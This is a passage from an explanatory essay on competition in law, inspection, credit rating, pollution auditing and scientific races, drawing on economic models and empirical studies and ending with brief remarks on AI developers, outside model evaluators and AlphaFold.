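In the cases discussed so far, somebody has always had the evidence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares the two procedures when an arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. He finds that the adversarial procedure is still better, because the arbitrator can decide which party has to prove its case.

Suppose a judge must decide whether a builder cracked a homeowner's pipe. Both answers are equally likely, and one photograph would settle it. The owner, who lives in the house, finds the photograph with probability 0.8, while the builder finds it with probability 0.2. Each shows it only if it helps him. If nobody shows it, the builder is probably innocent, because the owner would usually have found proof of his guilt. So the judge puts the burden of proof on the owner. She is wrong only when the builder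 is guilty and the owner missed the photograph, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 percent of cases. If the judge instead searches for herself and finds the photograph half the time, the average of the two parties' chances, she has to guess in the other half and is wrong in 25 percent of cases.

But the parties make two searches between them, while the judge makes one. If she could make both searches herself, she would miss the photograph in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of cases and be wrong in 8 percent, slightly fewer than with the two partisans. So in this example the advocates do better only if the court can't or won't search as thoroughly as they do.

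In 1999 the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a reason it might be unwilling. In their model, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, an employer can't see how hard the investigators work and can base their pay only on the final decision. Suppose an official must decide whether to move a boundary north, move it south or leave it alone. Looking for evidence on either side costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The boundary moves if there is evidence on only one side, and it stays if there is evidence on both sides or neither.

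The official could hire one neutral investigator and pay him a fee whenever the boundary moves. The boundary would move half the time if he looked only for northern evidence, and still half the time if he looked for both kinds, because two successes cancel out. The second search would therefore cost him 1 and earn him nothing. A fee for leaving the boundary alone would be worse, since he could collect it without searching at all.

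Now suppose the official hires an advocate for each side and pays 5 to whichever wins. If both search, the northern advocate wins a quarter of the time, so he expects to earn 1.25 for work that costs him 1. If he doesn't search, he never wins. The southern advocate is in the same position, so both search. The argument is weaker if investigators take pride in their work or if somebody can check their files.

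Partisans may also spend effort exaggerating. In Emons and Fluet's model, the parties know the true damages but can pay to distort them, for example by hiring a more pliable expert. A judge who expects exaggeration can correct for it and still reach the right figure, but the parties have spent money on distortion that helped nobody. Emons and Fluet find that the inquisitorial procedure is better when accuracy matters very little or a great deal, and that the adversarial procedure can be better in between. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, weigh the parties' better information against the investigator's neutrality and find that neither procedure is always better.

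The details of the rules can change the result. The American scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models it as a test that can catch a party hiding evidence but can also make an honest party look dishonest. In this model, cross-examination alone makes decisions worse. It shifts some mistakes from one side to the other and discourages both sides from gathering evidence, since good evidence is less likely to win. If the witness's own lawyer can then ask further questions, the court makes fewer mistakes with the evidence it has, but both sides are still discouraged from gathering evidence.

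### Experiments with procedure

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, tested such claims at the University of North Carolina in the 1970s. A 1972 experiment they ran with Allan Lind supports Fuller's argument. Decision makers who began with a bias relied on it less when two people presented the opposing facts than when one person presented all the facts.

Lind and colleagues tested Freedman's argument in a 1973 experiment. They gave 104 first-year law students a case in which Zemp had knocked his friend Adams down in a tavern and Adams had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. The students bought facts from the experimenter with points and chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, whose pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge decide fairly, and their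 pay did not depend on the verdict. The researchers also set the share of facts that favoured each student's side at 25, 50 or 75 percent.

The partisans searched harder than the neutral students only when the facts were against them, buying 26 facts on average while the neutral students bought about 20. About the same number of different facts reached the judge under every arrangement, but the mix differed.

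| Share of the facts found that favoured Adams | Share the judge saw from two neutral lawyers | From Adams's partisan and a neutral | From two partisans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 33% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% | 88% | 64% |

For two neutral lawyers and for two partisans, the third row follows from the first because it is the same case with the sides swapped. A partisan facing a neutral lawyer always tilted the evidence in his own favor. Two partisans balanced each other when the facts favored neither side, but otherwise they made the weaker side look stronger.

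The number of facts the students bought explains most of this. Among the partisan pairs, a student with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favourable. A student with the stronger case bought 17, about 13 of them favourable. Partisans gave the judge almost nothing that hurt their side, so the judge saw roughly 7 facts for the weaker case and 13 for the stronger, which means about 35 percent of the facts favoured the weaker case.

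Lind and colleagues think this tilt can be useful because the evidence that lawyers find first may be unrepresentative by chance, and the side it hurts has the strongest reason to keep looking. That is a fair point about real cases, but the experiment could not confirm it. The researchers had fixed the mix of facts, so more searching could not turn up a more representative one, and the extra effort gave the judge a less accurate picture.

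Block and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, tested whether each procedure brought out a hidden fact and led to the right decision. In the adversarial version, the two parties ran the proceedings while a referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran them and the parties were only witnesses. One party deserved to lose and knew something that would discredit him. The inquisitorial procedure did better when he alone knew it, but the adversarial procedure did better when his opponent had a clue to it and so knew what to ask about.

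Sometimes the decisive fact never came out, and Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that the decision makers then did not draw the inferences that Shin's model requires. Those in adversarial proceedings were more inclined to divide the money equally. In the case of the cracked pipe, an equal split would make an innocent builder pay for half the damage.

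### When one side has more money

The results with partisan students depend on the weaker side being able to afford more work. Suppose the facts in a case are evenly balanced, but a rich party can pay lawyers to find 30 of them and a poor party can pay for only 10. If each presents only the facts that help it, the judge sees 15 for the rich party and 5 for the poor one, so 75 percent of the evidence presented favors the rich party. If both parties double their spending, the judge sees 30 and 10. The proportion stays the same, and the lawyers earn twice as much.

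*The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower cost to society. But how much each party investigates depends mainly on its wealth, which can lead to large inequalities. An inquisitorial system may be better overall because the state controls all the spending. A state can also keep the adversarial system and pay for poor people's lawyers, but then the invisible-hand argument for trials depends on public funding as well as competition.

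### Whether a lawyer may do what would otherwise be wrong

In 1966 Freedman argued that a defence lawyer may cross-examine a witness to discredit her even when he knows she is telling the truth. A lawyer often knows that a witness is truthful only because his client told him so in confidence. If lawyers went easy on such witnesses, clients would learn to keep things from their lawyers, and some innocent people would hide facts that could save them.

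Freedman also argues from rights. *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (Freedman 1998) maintains that the framers made the adversary system part of the US Constitution. If an accused person has a right to a lawyer who is wholly on his side, the lawyer's permission to be partisan does not depend on whether partisan trials find the truth. This defence is strongest when the lawyer represents someone the state wants to imprison, and much weaker when the lawyer represents a bank in a dispute with a borrower.

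"The Lawyer as Friend" (1976), by the Harvard law professor Charles Fried, offered a defence that also covers civil cases. People may favour their friends over strangers who need help more, and Fried argued that a lawyer is a friend for a limited purpose. On this view, a lawyer may help a client escape a genuine debt when the lender has sued after the legal deadline, because it is the law that cancels the debt. But the lawyer may not lie or abuse a witness, because he would be committing those wrongs himself. Critics replied that friends don't charge for their help. A more serious difficulty is that a woman may lend her savings to a friend rather than to a needier stranger, but she may not help the friend keep the stranger's wallet, because friendship doesn't permit much harm to other people.

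In "The Adversary System Excuse" (1983), the philosopher David Luban challenged lawyers' claim that their role excuses them for harming innocent people. Lawyers justify the role by the adversary system, and the system by the good it does, so the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system. Luban examined the usual arguments for the system, including those from truth and from rights, and concluded that they do not show it to be better than the alternatives. The remaining argument is that it works about as well as they do and would be hard to replace. That is reason enough to keep the system, but it is too weak to excuse a lawyer for ruining somebody. Luban made an exception for most criminal defence, where the lawyer's role is to give one-sided protection against the state.

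The research on procedure mostly supports Luban's premise, since each system does better only under certain conditions. Crombag (2003) offers another point in the adversary system's favour, reporting in *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* that experimental subjects who can choose prefer adversarial procedures, whichever system they are used to. People may accept a defeat more readily if somebody fought for them. This is a reason to give everyone an advocate, but it does not justify letting advocates deceive.

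Some lawyers say they don't deceive anyone, because the rules of their profession make what would be lying in private life advocacy in court. Applbaum rejects this argument in *Ethics for Adversaries*. Rules do define some acts. Stealing a base isn't theft, because without the rules of baseball there would be no such thing as stealing a base. But leading a jury to believe something false is deception whatever the rules say, and the witness whose reputation suffers never agreed to those rules. Applbaum also discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, beheaded him, and went on to execute the enemies of successive revolutionary governments. Sanson could appeal to his professional role every time, so that appeal can't show that any of the killings was right.

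Lawyers are also poor judges of when they have gone too far. Spamann (2024) found that law students overestimated their own side's case after working on it for 40 minutes or less, and that a simple intervention did not remove the bias. If lawyers were allowed to deceive only in a good cause, they would soon come to think their own cause was good.

### Firms that compete within limits

Heath extends this debate to business. Competing firms do things that would be unkind or worse elsewhere, such as deliberately taking away a neighbour's livelihood. Heath thinks this is permissible because price competition makes markets more efficient, which is its purpose. His position is known as the market failures approach because it does not permit firms to exploit market failures. A firm may drive a rival out of business by undercutting its prices, but it may not profit from pollution, customers' ignorance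 or barriers that keep competitors out, or lobby against regulation that would correct such failures. These limits come from the conditions of the first welfare theorem.

Heath argues that the law can't handle all this alone. Rules are costly to enforce, and a regulator often learns of a danger long after the firm does, so the firm has to restrain itself in the meantime. He is responding to the view that the government can ban pollution that does too much harm, and firms may do whatever remains legal.

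Another objection is that efficiency is too narrow a goal. A firm can respect all of Heath's limits and still pay its cleaners very little. Heath answers that governments should deal with inequality through taxes and transfers. Firms are badly placed to do it, since each sees only its own workers and customers, and competitors would undercut a firm that charged extra to help the poor. This division of labour is reasonable where governments do their part, but it does little for the cleaners where they don't.

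Economists have a more technical objection, the problem of the second best. When a market has several failures, correcting one of them can make things worse. In the market with eight traders, when each sale harmed outsiders, the total gain was larger with one sale than with two. If the sellers secretly agreed to sell only one unit, they would break Heath's rules but raise the total gain. A defender of Heath can answer that firms are unlikely to identify such cases honestly, since every cartel would claim that its own case was one of them. That answer supports the rules as a general policy, but the defender must then concede that following them doesn't always make a market more efficient.

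The hardest objection to restraint in a close race is that it may achieve nothing. If a careful firm loses its customers to a careless one, the public suffers the same harm from a different supplier. This argument doesn't excuse every firm that makes it, because customers don't always leave and a rival may follow a good example. Where it is true, Heath's ban on opposing corrective regulation matters more, because a common rule would let the firm be careful without losing its customers. An AI developer that joins a race it considers dangerous also faces the question of whether restraint would achieve anything, with more at stake.

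## Inspectors and rating agencies paid by those they judge

Car inspectors, credit-rating agencies and pollution auditors are often hired by the people they judge, unlike a judge in court, whom neither side hires. They compete for work, so if those people want a lenient verdict, lenient inspectors, agencies and auditors get more of it.

Suppose a driver's car pollutes more than the law allows. A repair would cost him 400, and without it the fumes will do 1,000 worth of harm to other people. If the only garage in town fails the car, he has to pay for the repair. If there are two garages, he can go to the one that will pass the car, and he will probably return there for new brakes. Each garage therefore gains by being more lenient than the other. Line 2 of the invisible-hand argument is true here, since a garage earns more by giving its customer what he wants. Line 4 is false, because the harm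 to other people (an externality) is larger than what the driver saves.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests from 11,423 of these stations between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, so stations can't compete on price, but they can attract drivers by passing their cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year. Losing a customer is expensive, because servicing and repairing a car can cost its owner over $2,000 a year, and about half of that is typically gross profit.

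A station could also make money by failing cars and charging for the repairs. But the driver can take the car elsewhere for a second test, and if it still fails after $450 of repairs, he can get a one-year exemption.

Cheating is fairly easy. A modern car's computer stores a fault code when the emissions controls go wrong. A mechanic can erase the code and test the car before the computer detects the fault again.

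Bennett and colleagues could not watch mechanics do this, so they compared pass rates at stations with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood and year. Each extra rival was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Because only 7 percent of cars fail, that is roughly one in every eighty failing cars. The increase for the first rival was about three times this average, and the estimated pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

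Several patterns suggest that stations pass more cars when they have more rivals because they compete for customers, not because mechanics in crowded districts learn tricks from one another. Some stations test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of stations nearby. Extra rivals also made no difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less inclined to switch garages. They raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, but hardly at all for newer cars. The older cars can take the test with two of the computer's self-checks incomplete, while newer cars are allowed only one, which makes them harder to pass by erasing codes. New stations, which cannot win drivers with an introductory price, responded to rivals at least three times as strongly as established ones.

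These comparisons make leniency the most likely explanation, but Bennett and colleagues don't call the link causal, because the stations' locations weren't random. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have failed if no station had a rival nearby. They also compare the extra pollution to that of a million additional cars. That figure assumes the wrongly passed cars are among the dirtiest 1 percent, which seems too pessimistic when 7 percent of cars fail.

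Even stations with many rivals failed about 6 or 7 percent of cars, so a driver could not count on the station next door to pass the car, though a mechanic might say it would do so anyway.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Agencies once charged investors for ratings, but in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread, they began charging borrowers instead. A borrower wants a high rating because it makes borrowing cheaper. Regulations also stop many institutions from buying bonds below "investment grade", the upper part of the scale.

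Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating business. Their competitor Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) tested this by comparing how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in industries where Fitch grew faster and in those where it grew more slowly.

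Their ratings tended to rise as Fitch's share grew. A 14-point rise in its percentage share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself and allowed for its finances. The ratings also became less informative. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade firms where Fitch's share was 13 percent, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was 31 percent. These ratios are rough because the sample had fewer than two hundred defaults. But bond prices also suggest that ratings became less informative, since the link between a bond's rating and the interest investors demanded was about a third weaker at the higher share.

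Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn an extra $2 million today by inflating a rating, with one chance in ten that investors find out and stop trusting it. If it expects $30 million in future profits, inflating the rating costs it $3 million on average, so it stays honest. If a new rival halves those profits, the average cost falls to $1.5 million, and inflating pays. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or twenty years before the final repayment is due, so investors are slow to discover a bad rating.

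Borrowers shopping around and publishing only their best rating cannot explain much here, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the borrower pays. Something else about an industry might have both attracted Fitch and changed the ratings, which is harder to rule out. Becker and Milbourn found no clear link between Fitch's share and an industry's borrowing or profits, which makes this explanation less likely but does not settle the question.

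Later evidence on government debt is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been lenient, and pressure from regulators weakened the agencies' tendency to inflate ratings. After the car lender Tricolor collapsed, Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reported concern that ratings may be "systemically inflated" in private credit, which is lending by investment funds and other non-banks.

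### A stricter newcomer

In 2002 the head of Moody's, Raymond McDaniel, told the American financial regulator that new rating agencies tended to win business by offering higher ratings. He had an interest in keeping competitors out, and the opposite had already happened in the market for rating insurance companies.

For decades, A.M. Best was the only agency that rated American insurers. S&P entered in the late 1980s, and *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) explains why it was profitable for S&P to set stricter standards. Suppose A.M. Best gives the same grade to every insurer that scores between 80 and 100 for financial strength. Customers who know only the grade will treat each of these insurers as a 90. An insurer at 82 benefits from this, but an insurer at 98 would pay for a second rating that nobody below 95 can get. A new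 agency can therefore attract the strongest insurers in each grade by setting a higher standard.

The data fit this account. Doherty and colleagues estimate that the average insurer that asked S&P for a rating between 1989 and 1998 was 56 percent less likely to fail within a year than the average insurer rated by A.M. Best, yet the two agencies' average ratings were about the same. When both agencies rated an insurer, they agreed 58 percent of the time. S&P's rating was lower 38 percent of the time and higher only 4 percent. In 1992, apparently in response, A.M. Best split its highest grade in two, so customers learned more from its ratings too.

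Like the borrowers, the insurers paid for their own ratings, so the source of the fee cannot explain the difference. The purpose of the rating explains it. Companies that buy insurance care whether the insurer will be able to pay claims, and brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. A strong insurer therefore gains from a rating that weaker insurers cannot get. Insurers that sold mainly to households were less likely to ask S&P for a rating, which makes sense because state funds protect those customers if an insurer fails.

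No regulation required insurers to have a rating, so a rating that nobody believed would have been worth little. A bond rating also determines which institutions may legally buy the bond, whether or not they believe the rating. An emissions certificate has almost no use beyond making it legal to drive the car, since few people would think better of a driver for passing an unusually strict test.

Doherty and colleagues also note that S&P's arrival took insurance ratings from one agency to two, whereas Fitch's growth took bond ratings from two to three. A second opinion may add more than a third. The two studies also examined different effects of competition. Doherty and colleagues' theory assumes that an agency knows exactly how strong each insurer is and only chooses how much to reveal, so it leaves out the temptation to do careless research. They acknowledge that competition could produce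 both finer grades and less careful research.

A rating agency that depends on fees from the companies it rates can even be stricter than a public regulator. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, find that A.M. Best assesses insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more adequately than American regulators do in their capital standards.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

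Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit from an auditor whom the factory chooses and pays. As safeguards, auditors must be recertified every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports. Even so, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

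Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a two-year reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common pool, which the researchers had raised, and nothing from the factory.
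- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. The engineers repeated some readings there too towards the end, without warning the auditors that they might.

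Audit reports under the old system were largely false. Auditors reported that 93 percent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Auditors most often reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to be legal and high enough to look plausible. They seem to have given such readings even to some very clean factories, presumably because inventing a number was cheaper than measuring one.

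**Share of particle readings just below the legal limit**

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 73% | 19% |
| **Reformed system** | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The reform cut this by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more violations at the factories that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

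When the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories about six months after the last audits, the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

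Duflo and colleagues cannot say for certain which part of the reform made auditors more accurate, because they had too few factories to test each part separately. The best evidence is for paying auditors by accuracy. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at the reformed factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. But the bonus began at all the reformed factories at the same time, so some other change that year could have caused the rise. The evidence for the repeat visits is weaker. Auditors became more accurate under the old system after the engineers unexpectedly checked one of their factories there. More money alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, since the same firms kept reporting falsely at factories outside the reform. No comparison isolates the effect of assigning auditors at random.

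Each part probably depends on the others. If engineers checked the readings but factories chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor work. If the regulator assigned auditors but nobody checked their readings, an auditor could take a bribe or make up readings without visiting the factory. And 24,000 rupees is too little to pay for a proper audit, whoever chooses the auditor.

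### Who hires the judge

The auditors in Gujarat were as self-interested under the new system as before, but they could now earn more by being accurate. Judges largely compete to supply what the people who choose and pay them want, and someone who needs only a pass will seldom pay for rigour. An AI company that hires outside evaluators to test its models for dangerous abilities can likewise pick a lenient one and drop a strict one, unless customers or regulators can tell the difference. To discourage this, somebody else could assign the evaluators, pay them from a common pool and repeat some of their tests, as in Gujarat. Some 2026 proposals would embed evaluators in the companies, where they may see more, but it would still matter who picks and pays them.

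## Races to be first in science and patents

Only one laboratory can be the first to publish the structure of a protein, whereas several garages in one town can make a living from inspecting cars. A competitor's reward in such a race depends on whether it finishes before its rivals, and only partly on how much good its work does. Line 2 of the invisible-hand argument, that a competitor earns more by giving people more of what they want, therefore holds mainly to the extent that people want the result sooner.

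### How much rivals spend to win

The standard model of a contest, by the American economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle. Each rival buys as many tickets as he likes at a price of 1 apiece, and one ticket wins a prize worth *V*. If a rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, he wins with probability *x*/(*x* + *Y*), so his expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

One more ticket raises his expected winnings by about *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², and he keeps buying until this falls to 1, the price of a ticket. If there are *n* equal rivals who each spend *x*, then *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1. So each rival spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*. For a prize of 100:

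| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises towards the value of the prize. If all ten rivals halved their spending, the total would fall from 90 to 45 and each would have the same chance of winning as before. But each would then gain by spending a little more.

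Total spending also depends on how strongly spending affects who wins. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* describes a general version of the contest in which a rival who spends twice as much as another may be more than twice as likely to win. If he is four times as likely, two rivals spend 50 each and use up the whole prize. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites many laboratory experiments in which people spent more than the equilibrium amount the theory predicts.

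Ten laboratories looking for the same drug will probably find it sooner than one would, whereas ten companies that spend the same money lobbying for one licence produce nothing for anyone else.

### Patent races

Economists disagree about how much competition is good for invention. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, contrasts two traditions. Smith's invisible-hand argument supports breaking up monopolies. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that temporary monopolies were useful, since firms innovate in the hope of winning one and later innovators take it away.

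Loury modelled the race for a patent, as did Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz in 1980. In their models, a firm that spends more on research has a better chance of a breakthrough at any moment, but past spending does not help. A firm that has searched for five years is no closer than one that started yesterday, so no firm can pull ahead and discourage the rest. Some later models of competing AI developers build on these patent-race models.

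A simplified race shows how the number of competitors can be too large or too small. Suppose a discovery is worth 120 to society, including the inventor. A laboratory pays 15 to join the race and then makes the discovery at a rate of one in ten per year. People discount future benefits at 10 percent a year. With *n* laboratories, the discovery is worth 120 × *n*/(*n* + 1) today. One laboratory produces a net gain to society of 60 − 15 = 45, two produce 80 − 30 = 50, and three produce 90 − 45 = 45, so two is the best number.

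The laboratories care only about the value the winner can keep. If that value is *V*, each of *n* laboratories expects to receive *V*/(*n* + 1), and new ones join as long as this covers the cost of 15.

| What the winner keeps | Laboratories that join | Total gain to society |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 2 | 50 |
| 120 | 7 | 0 |

If the winner keeps the whole 120, seven laboratories join and their costs use up everything the discovery is worth. The seventh adds only about 2 to the discovery's value, by bringing it forward a little, but it expects to earn 15. The other 13 is money its rivals would otherwise have expected to earn. This is the externality that leads to too much entry in Loury's model. If the winner can keep only 25, even a laboratory with no rivals would expect to earn 12.50, too little to cover its costs, so nobody looks for the discovery. Inventors often can keep only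 a small share of an invention's value, because competitors copy them, patents expire and customers pay less than the invention is worth to them.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American firms returned at least twice as much to society as to the firms themselves, even after counting the business those firms took from rivals. That suggests firms do too little research on average, though too many may still enter some races.

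### Whether more competition means more invention

In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues compared patents with profit margins in British industries between 1973 and 1994, treating low margins as a sign of strong competition. As competition increased, patenting first rose and then fell, in an upside-down U. They explained the rise by arguing that firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of their rivals. They attributed the fall to firms that are far behind, which stop trying when competition is fierce because they would earn little even after catching up.

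Later studies have found different relationships between competition and innovation. Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative one in American data in 2013. Bloom, Mirko Draca and Van Reenen reported in 2016 that European firms facing more competition from Chinese imports patented more, while David Autor and colleagues found in 2020 that American firms patented less. These results may be compatible, because in Aghion's theory the effect depends on how far apart the firms are technologically. But they give little support to the claim that more competition always produces more invention, or that a moderate amount is best everywhere.

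Patent counts are also a poor measure of how carefully inventors work. In most countries the first inventor to file gets the patent. Scholars have worried that this makes inventors rush to file and refine their inventions less, according to a review in the online law journal Jotwell. This worry was hard to test because quality is hard to measure in most fields.

### The race to publish protein structures

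*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies the race to be first in structural biology, where the quality of the work can be measured. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which drug designers use. They usually grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model take time. Scientists deposit their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores them all in the same way.

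A scientist in this field has to decide when to stop improving her work and publish it. Suppose it would earn credit worth 80 if she published now and 100 if she spent another six months on it. Without rivals, she would wait. If there is an even chance that a rival publishes in the meantime and cuts her credit to 50, waiting is worth 75 on average, so she publishes now. Important proteins attract more rivals, so Hill and Stein predicted that scientists would do their lowest-quality work on the most important proteins.

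Hill and Stein made four measurements for this comparison. They measured a protein's importance by predicting how often other scientists would cite the paper in its first three years, using only what was known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about the protein. They counted a protein as competitive if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar structure when the first team's became public. They measured speed as the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit. They measured quality by combining the sharpness of the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data the scientist had set aside, and the share of the protein's building blocks bent at implausible angles.

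These measures are good but incomplete. The predictions explain only about 18 percent of the variation in how highly cited the papers were. The measure of competition misses rivals who gave up early, and the measure of speed leaves out the months or years spent growing crystals.

The sample contained 20,434 proteins whose structure nobody had deposited before. University and company laboratories solved 16,215 of them. Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. About 6 percent of the less important proteins were in a race, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more important ones. Scientists typically took 1.8 years to finish a structure. They finished structures of the more important proteins about two and a half months sooner than those of the less important ones, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations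 lower.

Allowing for protein size, which is a good guide to difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to important proteins being harder to solve. Most of it also remained when Hill and Stein compared proteins from the same senior scientist, which suggests that careless scientists preferring famous proteins isn't the main cause either.

Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories, so they had less reason to worry that a rival would publish first. The gap was smaller in their work, but it should have been just as large if hidden difficulty explained all of it.

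| From less important to more important proteins | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time between experiment and deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower |

The two kinds of team did work of similar quality on the least important proteins. On the important ones, the structural-genomics groups, which were under less pressure, slowed down, while the other teams sped up. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural-genomics groups may also have raced a little.

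However, the groups also had larger teams than other laboratories, worked on simpler proteins and deposited their structures about a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote a paper. The comparison accounts for any such difference that is the same for all proteins. It would still mislead if the important proteins that other laboratories took on were especially difficult in ways that the proteins' size did not reveal.

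A survey experiment avoids this problem by assigning competition at random. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project, telling some that a rival was very unlikely and others that one was almost certain. The first group expected to take 17 months to finish, and the second expected to take 11. But the second group's score for checks such as repeating key experiments was only 3.4 percent lower. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers in several sciences found similar effects in most fields. These answers are about imaginary projects, and fewer than one in ten of the people contacted completed the wider survey. They are stronger evidence that rivals make scientists hurry than that hurrying does serious damage.

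### Whether the speed was worth it

A rough early result does little harm if others can build on it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from over 700 species of bird. If he had rushed and covered only 350, somebody else could have added the rest without repeating his work. But to improve a blurred protein structure, a second team usually has to grow new crystals and start again. If rushed work takes six months and careful work takes a year, the two teams together spend 18 months on a structure the first team could have produced in 12.

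Researchers may be able to understand what a protein does from a rough structure, but drug designers need a sharp one. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories were not sharp enough to meet a common standard for drug design.

Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, at $120,000 a structure. The upper figure includes every repeated structure, which surely overstates the cost of racing, since scientists also solve a protein again to see how a drug attaches to it. The lower figure includes only repeats that brought a full improvement in quality, but some of those would have happened without a race.

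The study cannot show whether faster discovery made up for the lower quality. Competition seems to have brought important structures forward by about four months, at least in the stage Hill and Stein could time. When another team improved a structure, the improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear. So somebody who needed only a rough shape gained a few months, while a drug designer may have waited years for a structure that a careful first team could have supplied a few months later. Weighing these effects would require knowing what each use was worth, how hard scientists would have worked without rivals, and whether as many would have entered the field. Hill and Stein therefore do not recommend any particular level of competition.

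The estimates above describe the period when an experiment was usually the only way to get a structure. That changed in July 2021, when scientists gained access to hundreds of thousands of structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

### Rules that take the pressure off

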